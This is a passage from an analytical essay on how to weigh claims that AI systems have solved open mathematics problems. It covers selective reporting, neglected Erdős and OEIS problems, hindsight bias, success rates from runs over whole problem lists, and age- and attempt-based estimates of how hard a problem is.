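The ratios of 2.2 to 1 and 6.7 to 1 also depend on somebody choosing one problem at random and reporting the result whether the system succeeds or fails. Most news of AI solutions does not come about this way. Tao (2026) explained in a January post on Mastodon that people and companies have little incentive to report that their system made no progress, and that such reports are less likely to spread. A few months later he described AI successes to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

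Suppose, in the same example, that a company privately gives its system many problems and announces only that the system solved at least one. The table shows how strongly this announcement supports "strong" over "weak".

| Problems tried privately | List nobody had tried | List with five failures per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 to 1 | 6.70 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.09 to 1 | 3.41 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

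Selective reporting does the most damage when the problems are neglected. With enough attempts, even a weak system will solve something, so an announced solution no longer distinguishes it from a strong one. On the untried list, ten attempts are enough to make the announcement almost useless as evidence of ability. On the list with five failed attempts per problem, a weak system needs many more attempts before it is likely to succeed, so the announcement remains useful for longer.

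Publishing the failures would remove most of this distortion. Out of 100 untried problems, a strong system would solve about 47 and a weak one about 22, and the full results would make the difference obvious. Even a list of neglected problems can be a good test if the testers disclose every attempt.

Companies have mostly not done this. According to Epoch AI, the most impressive results so far have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. Independent efforts are more open. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, documents both successful and unsuccessful attempts. Tao praised it and concluded from it that the true success rate on Erdős problems in January 2026 was only a percentage point or two. But the website marks a problem as "solved" if the model's output claims a solution, even if no one has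 checked it, so it may overstate the successes.

Success rates look much higher in research papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 records of named open problems, of which only 103, or 14%, were still open. This is only roughly comparable with Tao's figure, because many of the papers describe joint work by people and AI, and some used newer systems. But mathematicians seldom write papers about problems they made no progress on, so the share of solved problems in papers is bound to be much higher than the share of attempts that succeed.

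Neglect also affects the review's count. At least 36 of the records concern problems first posed in 2026, which few people can have had time to try before an AI system did.

### Tao's other criticisms of the evidence

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, argues that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". The shortcomings he lists include selective reporting and non-scientific incentives. He says that people often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He adds that they sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true.

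These omissions matter because "AI can do research mathematics" can mean many different claims. Tao writes it as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" must be specified before anyone can test the claim, but the announcement of a solved problem usually specifies little besides the task.

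Tao says that the AI industry's finances reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. Neglected problems provide many such achievements, because a company can solve a long list of them quickly and each counts as a solved "open problem", even if nobody had tried it before.

**Attempts and computing cost.** One of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Problem 74 cost only $47, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with this system, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures the system solved. Reporting only the cost of a successful attempt can therefore make such results seem much cheaper than they are. A larger budget can also make a weak system look strong, because it allows more or longer attempts.

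In January 2026, Tao observed that the more of a solution came from AI, the less difficult or novel it tended to be. Systems working alone produced short proofs by standard techniques. Harder solutions came from long exchanges between people and AI, and in the most difficult papers people did most of the mathematics and used AI for tasks such as code, references and pictures. Counting all of these as "solved by AI" would wrongly suggest that AI solved the hardest problems as independently as the easiest ones.

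That trade-off is weaker now that OpenAI's system has solved the unit distance problem autonomously, but the distinction still matters for counting. As of 30 June 2026, Tao's public record had more entries for formalisation, for human-AI collaboration, and for literature searches than for AI working alone, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

**Earlier literature.** If a solution is in the training data, a weak system may reproduce it as easily as a strong one. If a fifth of the untried problems in the example have published solutions that both systems know, a solved problem favours the hypothesis that the system is strong by only 1.5 to 1, down from 2.2 to 1. Epoch AI notes that reliance on earlier work ranges from repeating a known proof to combining known techniques in a way that can be real research. Counts of solved problems can also include old answers. The oldest entry among the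 fully resolved problems in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Nagell proved in 1948.

Epoch AI adds that people rarely give different models the same problems. When a new model solves a neglected problem, an older model might have solved it too if anyone had tried it, so the date of the solution may reflect when somebody gave the problem to a model rather than when AI became able to solve it.

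Tao gives First Proof as an example of better evidence. It tests AI systems on research problems that their contributors have solved, but whose solutions they have never posted online. Because the contributors have already solved each problem, nobody has to infer its difficulty from how long it has been open.

### Calling a problem easy because AI solved it

Dismissing every AI solution would be the opposite mistake. The Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes. The problem was not necessarily very hard, since few people may have tried it in those 60 years. It was not necessarily easy either, since a mathematician might have needed much longer than ChatGPT did.

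The sceptic has a point, because a solution is some evidence that the problem was easy. In the example, suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees it solve a problem from the list with five failures. The probability that the problem was easy should rise from 2% to 13%, and the probability that the system is strong from 50% to 87%. On the untried list, the probability that the problem was easy should rise from 33% to 73%, so it is reasonable to suspect that a problem was easy when an AI system solves it and nobody had tried it before.

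It is a mistake to treat this suspicion as a certainty and conclude that, because AI solved the problem, the problem must have been easy and solving it proves little. In the example, someone who reasons this way will always use the ratio for easy problems, 1.5 to 1, even when the system has solved a medium problem and the correct ratio is 10 to 1. No result could then disprove their claim that AI solves only easy or neglected problems, because they would reclassify any problem it solved as easy.

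Hindsight bias and the "AI effect" make this mistake more likely. Hindsight bias makes an answer seem more obvious once people know it. The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A short proof encourages both because it is quick to read, however long it took to find. Epoch AI warns that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

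Problem 124 shows how to argue more carefully that a problem was easy. It concerns which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of given numbers. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave it to Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, which found a short elementary proof. Bloom called the proof very simple in hindsight, but said he would have expected Erdős and his co-authors to spot it.

Erdős posed the problem in three papers but left out a condition in two of them. Aristotle solved the version without the condition, which follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. The version with the condition remained open. Anyone can check these facts, and they support calling the version without the condition easy, regardless of whether AI solved it.

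Other judgments are harder to assess because they were made after the problems were solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists early AI solutions under the heading of "low-hanging" Erdős problems and describes Problem 728 as minor and solvable by known methods. This is probably right, since people had reconstructed the intended version only a few months before AI solved it. But the label dates from November 2026, ten months after the solution. Feng and colleagues also saw the answers before concluding that the problems their system answered had been obscure rather than difficult, but they had better grounds than hindsight because most of the answers turned out to be in print already.

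The simplest protection against hindsight is to judge a problem's difficulty before anyone knows whether AI can solve it, as Bloom did for the 68 conjectures. In Problem 74, for example, Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it is very close to needing only two. They suspected that such graphs exist however strictly one defines "very close". GPT-6 Astra gave an elementary proof that, if the definition is strict enough, no such graph exists and three colours are enough.

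Before Problem 74 was solved, Bloom had chosen it as one of the most difficult and interesting open Erdős problems. A sceptic who says it must have been easy would have to say that Bloom misjudged it. That would also be a reason to doubt his judgment of the other 67 conjectures, most of which GPT-6 Astra failed to solve. If many of those were easy too, people should be able to solve them with modest effort, and this can be tested.

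For problems that AI solved before anyone made such a selection, the published record can serve a similar purpose. Bloom and Epoch AI single out Problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183 as famous problems with numerous papers and partial results. Those papers predate the AI solutions, so nobody can reasonably call the problems neglected. Epoch AI also reports Bloom's estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the benchmark's calibre before August 2026. He made this estimate after the solutions appeared, so hindsight may have influenced which ones he counted.

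## What AI runs over whole problem lists found

A sweep runs an AI system on every problem in a list fixed in advance and counts the failures as well as the solutions. Its success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Epoch AI calls solutions announced without the failures "a numerator without a denominator". The first large sweeps of open problems used systems from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer systems have already done several times better on one of the lists.

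### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the research agent that found answers to Problems 397 and 1089, on all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. Aletheia uses the model Gemini Deep Think to write solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier then checks them. Feng and colleagues needed the verifier because they had too few experts to read answers to every problem. The verifier marked 212 answers as possibly correct.

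Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the problems, quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts to examine. They could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
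| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of Aletheia's answers, 63 were technically correct, but in 50 of them it had interpreted the problem in a way Erdős did not intend, which often made the problem trivial. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous notation or definitions, since nobody had given Aletheia the conventions explained on Bloom's site. Sometimes the problem statement was wrong. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question listed as Problem 75, which the site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues concluded that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

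Of the 13 answers that were correct as intended, nine were to problems that people had already solved. For five of these, Aletheia found a solution in the literature. For the other four, it worked out a solution and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues say that checking whether solutions were new, and whether they addressed the intended problem, took longer than any other step. They at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature. In the 5 February 2026 version of their paper, they count four, to Problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051.

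Only the solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 settle the whole problem. Problem 652 follows immediately from a known theorem of János Pach and Micha Sharir about how often points can lie on curves. Aletheia answered the first of Problem 1040's two questions with a simple example, but its argument for the second was wrong.

The solution to Problem 654 is elementary. Erdős asked whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3<sup>*k*</sup> and −3<sup>*k*</sup>, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions 2<sup>*j*</sup> and −2<sup>*j*</sup>, with *k* and *j* both running from 10 upwards. Each point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2<sup>*j*</sup> and −2<sup>*j*</sup>, so the *n*/2 points on the horizontal axis contribute only *n*/4 distances,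 and the total is below 3*n*/4. By symmetry, the same is true of every point on the horizontal axis.

No four of the points lie on a circle. A circle meets each axis at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would pass through two on each axis. By a standard theorem about chords, the two distances from the origin along one axis would then have the same product as the two along the other. That would make a power of 3 equal to a power of 2, which is impossible for these exponents. Erdős had called the question "perhaps too optimistic". He had also asked a weaker version in which no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that was wrong.

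The sweep's success rate was 1.9% (13 of 700), 0.6% (the four new solutions) or 0.3% (the two that were new and complete), depending on what counts as a success. *From Solvers to Research* argues that 13 out of 700 should not be treated as a rate of successful proof, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody independently checked that all 700 problems were open. The sweep may have missed some correct answers, since the experts graded only the answers that the AI verifier had passed.

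### What "obscurity rather than difficulty" covers

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems their agent resolved had remained open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". This is hard to dispute for the nine with earlier solutions, which the list's maintainers did not know about. For the four new solutions, the conclusion depends on the opinion of the team's experts, who thought that none would make a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of student exercises for anyone who knew the literature.

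Problem 1051 is a partial exception. It concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, … that eventually grow at least as fast as *c*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> for some *c* greater than 1. The question is whether the sum of 1/(*a*<sub>*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) over all *n* is always irrational, and Aletheia proved that it is. Mathematicians had published on closely related problems without settling this one. Feng and colleagues call it "slightly non-trivial". A generalisation people worked out with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think became a research paper.

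Their conclusion doesn't extend to the other 687 problems. If a system can solve only easy problems, the ones it solves will be easy, whether the rest are easy, hard or a mix. Aletheia may have failed on a problem because the problem was hard, or because the system missed a short argument that the right expert would have found. Both kinds of failure occurred, since the 687 include some of Erdős's most famous questions and also Problem 846, which another DeepMind system solved with a short argument within months.

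### A public log of failed and successful attempts

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, mostly records GPT-5.2 Pro's attempts at Erdős problems and MathOverflow questions. Outside contributors can add attempts and nobody fixed the full list beforehand, so it is not quite a run over a whole problem list.

"Solved" on the site is only the model's own claim, so reviewers can add a label such as "incorrect", "trivial", "known" or "technicality". A "technicality" is an answer that fits the wording of a problem but misses its point. Fifty of Aletheia's answers would have been labelled this way. Attempts nobody has checked are labelled "unreviewed".

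Tao inferred a success rate of one or two percent from this log. With a little over 600 problems open, that would mean roughly 6 to 12 solutions, which he considered an impressively large number. He added that the successes were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum" and that they did not indicate that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

Tao's figure is close to Aletheia's 1.9%, but that rate includes problems with known solutions. It was also hard to tell whether individual solutions were new. Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. According to Feng and colleagues, this problem also turned out to have an earlier solution, which used a different argument.

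### A search for Lean proofs

In the Aletheia study, people had to find and reject 137 wrong answers. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, avoided this by requiring Lean proofs. Their Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file with a precise statement and a gap where the proof should be. A language model fills the gap with a plan and smaller lemmas, and Lean reports any errors after each change. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad problems, tries to prove the remaining lemmas. Another language model ranks the unfinished proofs, and the search continues from the more promising ones.

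Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements available in the Formal Conjectures project in early February 2026. They stopped work on any statement still unresolved after 3,000 rounds. The system proved or disproved nine (2.5%), and experts checked that each Lean statement matched the intended question.

Epoch AI traced the nine statements to seven Erdős problems, because Formal Conjectures often lists the parts and variants of a problem separately. Epoch AI considers four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The table gives their standing as of September 2026.

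| Problem | What the system settled | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three parts, listed as two statements | Open |
| 26 | A variant that Gérald Tenenbaum posed | Resolved |
| 125 | The main question | Resolved |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős posed | Open |
| 152 | The main question | Resolved |
| 741 | Two parts, listed as two statements | Marked solved, but one reading of the first part is open |
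| 846 | The main question | Resolved |

Problem 741 is ambiguous because of the word "density", which roughly means the share of the whole numbers that a set contains. This share may not approach a limit, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The system first disproved a version that required an exact limit. Bloom suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the system then proved that version.

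The variant of Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to *N* in red and blue contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour. In 1981 Erdős asked whether the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit. The system proved that the gap is at least *k*. The proof is short. It starts with a colouring of the numbers below *W*(*k*) that has no *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and adds *k* more numbers one at a time. Each new number can be either colour, as long as this does not create *k* + 1 evenly spaced numbers of that colour.

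This could fail only if some new number *x* completed both a red sequence with spacing *r* and a blue one with spacing *b*. Since the original colouring had no such sequence of length *k*, each sequence must already include one of the newly added numbers, so *r* and *b* are both less than *k*. Then *x* − *rb* belongs to both sequences and would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible, so one of the colours always works.

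Problem 846 is also about avoiding patterns, and the system's solution is more inventive. If every finite subset of an infinite set of points has a large part with no three points on a line, must the whole set split into finitely many pieces, each with no three points on a line? The system took infinitely many objects and assigned a point to each pair, so that three points lie on a line exactly when the three pairs form a triangle. Results about triangles in graphs then show that the answer is no. An internal OpenAI model found the result independently, and a reader of Bloom's site pointed out that it also follows from an argument by Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales.

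"Obscurity" fits Problem 12 less well, because mathematicians had done some serious work on it. Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970 how dense a set can be if no element divides the sum of two larger ones, and others published partial results in later decades. But after the system answered two of the three parts, somebody noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper would have answered them too. The third part is still open and looks difficult.

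Most of the system's failed attempts do not seem to have come close to succeeding. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a random sample and often found that the system had moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma, which restated the problem in slightly different words. In other cases it relied on "established" results that do not exist.

### Why the success rate was higher on integer sequences

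Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the system on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences to which contributors add observations and conjectures. It proved 44 of them, or 8.9%, about three and a half times its rate on the Erdős statements. If the true rates were equal and the results independent, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

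One explanation is that people had put less work into the OEIS conjectures. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, collected information on the same 492 conjectures and thinks most have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry lists no links or references. This is indirect evidence, because a paper can cite a sequence without mentioning the conjecture, and a person can work on a conjecture without publishing. The Erdős list also includes many neglected problems. Still, if fewer people had tried the OEIS conjectures, more easy ones would have remained open, as in the probability model.

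But the two lists also differ in other ways that could raise or lower the rate.

Tsoukalas and colleagues included every Erdős statement that volunteers had formalized in Lean. For the OEIS, they started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. They later dropped eight for technical reasons. Picking good candidates for automated proof favours conjectures that suit the system, and excluding famous problems makes the list more neglected, so the effects of selection and neglect are hard to separate.

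By a rough calculation, the system's solve rate on the full OEIS collection would have equaled its rate on the Erdős problems if it had solved about 1.1% of the 2,157 conjectures outside the final list. For selection to explain the difference between the two rates, the conjectures Gemini chose would therefore have to be about eight times as likely to be solved as the others. That seems a lot to expect from one prompt, but nobody ran the system on the others.

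OEIS conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which are easy to express in Lean. Many Erdős problems need more complicated definitions, and their proofs may depend on known theorems that are not yet in Lean's library. A system can therefore find the right idea for an Erdős problem and still fail to produce a Lean proof.

Some OEIS conjectures can be disproved by calculation, because they extrapolate from computed terms and can fail at a later one. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured an upper bound for each term of a sequence, and a language model in Adamczewski's tests showed that the bound fails at term 550,172. A long computation can settle a question like this without much new mathematics. Few of the broader Erdős problems can be settled this way.

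**Similar conjectures.** Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, and another contributor, Peter Bala, proposed many that differ mainly in the sequence they are about. One method may solve several of these, so the 44 proofs are not 44 independent successes. The Erdős results have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the two proofs for Problem 12 use similar constructions.

**Earlier AI attempts.** By February 2026, people had been trying AI systems on Bloom's list for months and had removed some of its easier problems. The OEIS conjectures had received less publicity. If this lowered the solution rate for the Erdős problems, earlier effort explains part of the gap, but some of that effort was recent work with AI rather than decades of work by mathematicians.

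Less human effort probably explains some of the difference, but it is impossible to tell how much from these two rates. A better test would compare conjectures within one list, matched by subject and by how easily they can be written in Lean, and check whether the system solves fewer of those that more people have tried. This would require records of past attempts, which neither list has.

The rates also depend heavily on the system and its budget. Adamczewski gave newer general-purpose models the same 492 conjectures with only simple tools, and the models' rates were far above 8.9%.

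| System | Conjectures attempted | Spending limit for each | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | not comparable | 44 (8.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 147 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | random 100 of the 492 | $200 | 44 (44%) |

Some of the Lean statements may be easier than the conjectures they are supposed to express, and Adamczewski did not recheck them all. But this would not explain why newer models do so much better than AlphaProof Nexus on the same statements. Another AI system could therefore solve many of the conjectures only months after AlphaProof Nexus had failed to. In these tests, a tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by around ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off. By contrast, the best system in Epoch AI's standard test solved 3% of Bloom's selection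 of hard Erdős conjectures, with a limit of $300 per conjecture.

### Many solutions from a low success rate

A system with a low success rate can still solve many problems if the list is long. At 2%, it solves 12 out of 600. If the solutions appear one at a time over a few weeks, they can look like steady progress through the list, although 588 problems remain unsolved.

The 12 are also unlikely to be typical of the 600. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 500 neglected open problems and 500 that people have seriously tried to solve. Earlier attempts have removed most of the easy problems from the second group. An AI system solves 15 of the neglected problems (3%) and one of the others (0.2%). Its overall rate is 1.6%, within Tao's range for January 2026, but 94% of the problems it solves are neglected ones.

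Of the 984 problems left unsolved, 49% are neglected, almost the same share as in the original list. Someone who saw only the 16 solutions might wrongly conclude that nearly all open problems are neglected.

Aletheia's results show a similar imbalance. Nine of its 13 correct answers (69%) were to problems that already had solutions. Such problems probably made up a far smaller share of all 700, since people had already searched the literature for many of them, including with GPT-5. The imbalance arises because a problem with a forgotten solution is more likely than most to have an answer that an AI system can find or work out.

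Checking solutions can add to the imbalance, because a short argument by known methods is easier for an expert to verify and for a system to write in Lean than a long one that needs new theory. Problems with short solutions are the least likely to stay open once several competent people have tried them, so many of those still open are neglected.

The imbalance shrinks as systems improve. If a stronger system solved 30% of the neglected problems in the invented list and 10% of the others, it would solve 150 neglected problems and 50 others. Neglected problems would still make up 75% of the solutions, despite being only half the list, but the 50 others would be problems that people had seriously tried and failed to solve.

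## Estimating hardness from age and attempt history

The easiest way to estimate a problem's hardness is from its age, which most lists give. Age would be a good measure if mathematicians tried all problems about equally often.

### How long famous conjectures last

In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathered conjectures from Wikipedia and looked up when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The group updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports a half-life of about 100 years, meaning about half of the conjectures are still open a century after they were posed.

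Nobody knows how long the conjectures that are still open will last, but leaving them out would make the typical lifetime look too short. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each open conjecture only for as long as it has existed. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved three conjectures at ages 10, 40 and 100, and two others are still open at ages 20 and 60. At age 10, four of the five remain unsolved, so the estimated share still open falls to 80%. At age 40, the conjecture that is only 20 years old no longer counts, and two of the other three remain unsolved, so the share falls to two thirds of 80%, or 53%.

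An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the Wikipedia data closely. On this curve, mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of the open conjectures each year. The fit excludes the last point, at 750 years, where the estimate drops to zero because the longest-lived conjecture in the sample had been solved.

Hisano and Sornette had earlier studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open, in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They found that a solution rate of 1% a year described most of their data reasonably well. This rate gives an average wait of 100 years but a half-life of only 69, because a few very long waits raise the average. "100 years" therefore means different things in the two studies, and Hisano and Sornette's rate is about 1.7 times Bergal's.

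Hisano and Sornette also used a different method. They simulated a history in which the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year, a rate consistent with their data and close to world population growth, and gave each conjecture a random lifetime. With this growth, any list contains many young conjectures, so even if many problems take 300 years to solve, few are old enough to show it. They also dropped all solution times and ages under 20 years, because they suspected that Wikipedia was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had solved quickly.

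Hisano and Sornette set out to check a New Scientist estimate that P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. That estimate used only 18 problems, all already solved. Their own estimate was 41%, which matches a rate of 1% a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 years, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11%. P versus NP is still open, which is unsurprising on either figure.

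Hisano and Sornette cautioned that the data were too few, and the conditions of mathematical work too changeable, to draw a meaningful conclusion from their model. The journal version of their paper has the more guarded title *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2014).

### Years are not attempts

If the time to solve every conjecture followed the same exponential curve, a conjecture's age would not help us estimate its hardness. Mathematicians would be as likely to solve a 200-year-old conjecture next year as a 10-year-old one.

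*Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), a dataset built from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, uses each conjecture's age to estimate its chance of being solved by 2027 and by 2032. It applies Laplace's rule of succession, which is the Beta formula with *a* = *b* = 1, and counts each year without a solution as one failed trial. The chance of a solution in the next year is then about 8% at age 10 and 0.5% at age 200. The choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary and matters for young conjectures. A one-year-old conjecture has a 33% chance of being solved in the following year if each year is a trial, and 50% if each day is.

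Bergal's close exponential fit gives little sign that the yearly rate of solution falls with age, though one would expect some decline because the easier conjectures are solved first. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have hidden the decline, since more people were available to try the remaining conjectures, which were harder on average. The samples may also be too small to show it. Hisano and Sornette could not reliably distinguish the exponential distribution from three others, including the lognormal, for which the rate eventually falls.

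A problem's age measures its exposure, the time during which somebody could have tried it. But age is a distorted measure, because there were far fewer potential solvers in 1900 than in 2000. If the number of potential solvers grows by 2% a year, a problem open for 100 years has had only about 1.4 times as much exposure as one open for 50.

The survival formula depends on the number of attempts, and a problem may get dozens of attempts in a year or none. If people have attempted Wikipedia's conjectures fairly steadily, the conjectures' ages may still roughly indicate how much effort has gone into them. There is no reason to expect such steady attempts on the more obscure Erdős problems.

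Both studies also include only conjectures well known enough to be on Wikipedia. Bergal points out that people may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make conjectures in general look harder. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel. Hisano and Sornette think their data severely underrepresent conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve.

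Such rates carry over poorly to less famous problems, as the Erdős Problems database shows. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of its problems changed from open to solved. That is 10% to 16% of its open problems a year, depending on whether one divides by the nearly 700 open by the end of that period or the roughly 430 open near the start. The rate on Wikipedia was 1% or less. The difference would still be large if half of the 111 changes only recorded old solutions.

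### Asking how many people have tried

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems has a more direct measure. It began in early 2026 with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and grew to 50 in July. A computer program can check a proposed answer to each.

According to Epoch AI, the people who contributed the first problems estimated in a survey how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at each problem. Their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. These answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

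The mathematicians generally stressed that their time estimates might be "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks that such a large range of estimates still contains a bit of information, but pure guesses could also have a large range. The estimates would be easier to trust if problems with longer estimates took people or AI systems longer to solve.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this, or of whether the solved problems had fewer recorded attempts than the others. Little public data is available for such a test because Epoch AI's newer problem pages leave out the survey answers. Earlier versions of two pages, *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* and *Inverse Galois*, give ratings for problems that are now solved.

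| | Hypergraph problem | Galois group M<sub>23</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians highly familiar with it | about 10 | about 100 |
| Mathematicians who seriously tried it | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Time an expert would need | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
| Notability of a solution | moderately interesting | major advance in a subfield |
| Who gave the ratings | co-author of the paper that posed it | Epoch AI staff |
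| Who solved it | GPT-5.4 Pro | six mathematicians, with AI |

Both solved problems are rated at 5–10 attempts, near the lower end of the range. This is consistent with AI mostly solving the less-tried problems, but it could easily be chance. Without the ratings of the unsolved problems, we can't even tell whether the solved ones had fewer or more attempts.

The ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other. If five people had each worked full time on the hypergraph problem for the estimated time, with an independent 50% chance of solving it, the problem would have had only a 3% chance of staying open. With ten people, the chance would have been 0.1%. More likely, the attempts were much shorter, the people were less suited to the problem than the ideal expert, they all tried similar things, or the time estimate was too low. The survey does not distinguish between these possibilities,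 which imply very different levels of difficulty.

### Solved and removed problems

The hypergraph problem was the first in the benchmark to have a confirmed AI solution that counted. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained it from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave several models four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once. The older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time, as did Kimi K2.5 Thinking. Several companies' models seem to have become able to solve the problem at about the same time.

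In June, Claude Fable 5 found a description of the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers, which contains information about the symmetries of all polynomial equations over that number system. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q<sub>2</sub>*, GPT-5.5 Pro produced another solution two weeks later, and David Roe, the number theorist who had contributed the problem, worked with David Turturean to find out whether it could be fully proved.

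Two more solutions followed in August. Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three people found it with Claude. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) quotes one of them, Levent Alpöge, calling the work "weekend fun". The group also filled all the remaining gaps in the list of known orders up to 2,000. For M<sub>23</sub>, the mathematicians could not separate their own contributions from the AI's, so Epoch AI first credited people alone. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

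Epoch AI has removed two problems from its benchmark because they were not significant enough. In March it dropped one after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right. An AI system had already generated a solution, which people had developed further. In July it removed the hypergraph problem, which "in hindsight" fell below its minimum for notability. The lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old and two independent teams to have worked on it. The hypergraph problem comes from a 2019 paper, so it would have failed the age requirement, although Epoch AI does not give this as its reason for removing the problem.

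These removals concern importance rather than difficulty, but they could still bias a count. AI had already solved both problems when Epoch AI removed them. The three unsolved problems it removed by mid-September went for other reasons, such as a checking program that could not reliably recognise a correct answer. A comparison of the attempts on solved and unsolved problems will therefore miss some of the AI's less impressive successes if it leaves out the removed problems. Epoch AI had partly anticipated this issue. When unsure of a problem's tier, it chose the lower one, because it would be "disappointing" to downgrade a problem after somebody solved it.

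### What a count of attempts leaves out

Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed the hypergraph problem, which comes from a paper he wrote with Paul Larson, and described the people who had worked on it. A hypergraph is a collection of sets of points. *H*(*n*) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point is in at least one set and no selection of the sets has more than *n* points that are in exactly one selected set. For example, the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} contain three points, and no selection of them has more than two such points. No hypergraph with more than three points meets this limit, so *H*(2) = 3. The task was to find a better general lower bound for *H*(*n*).

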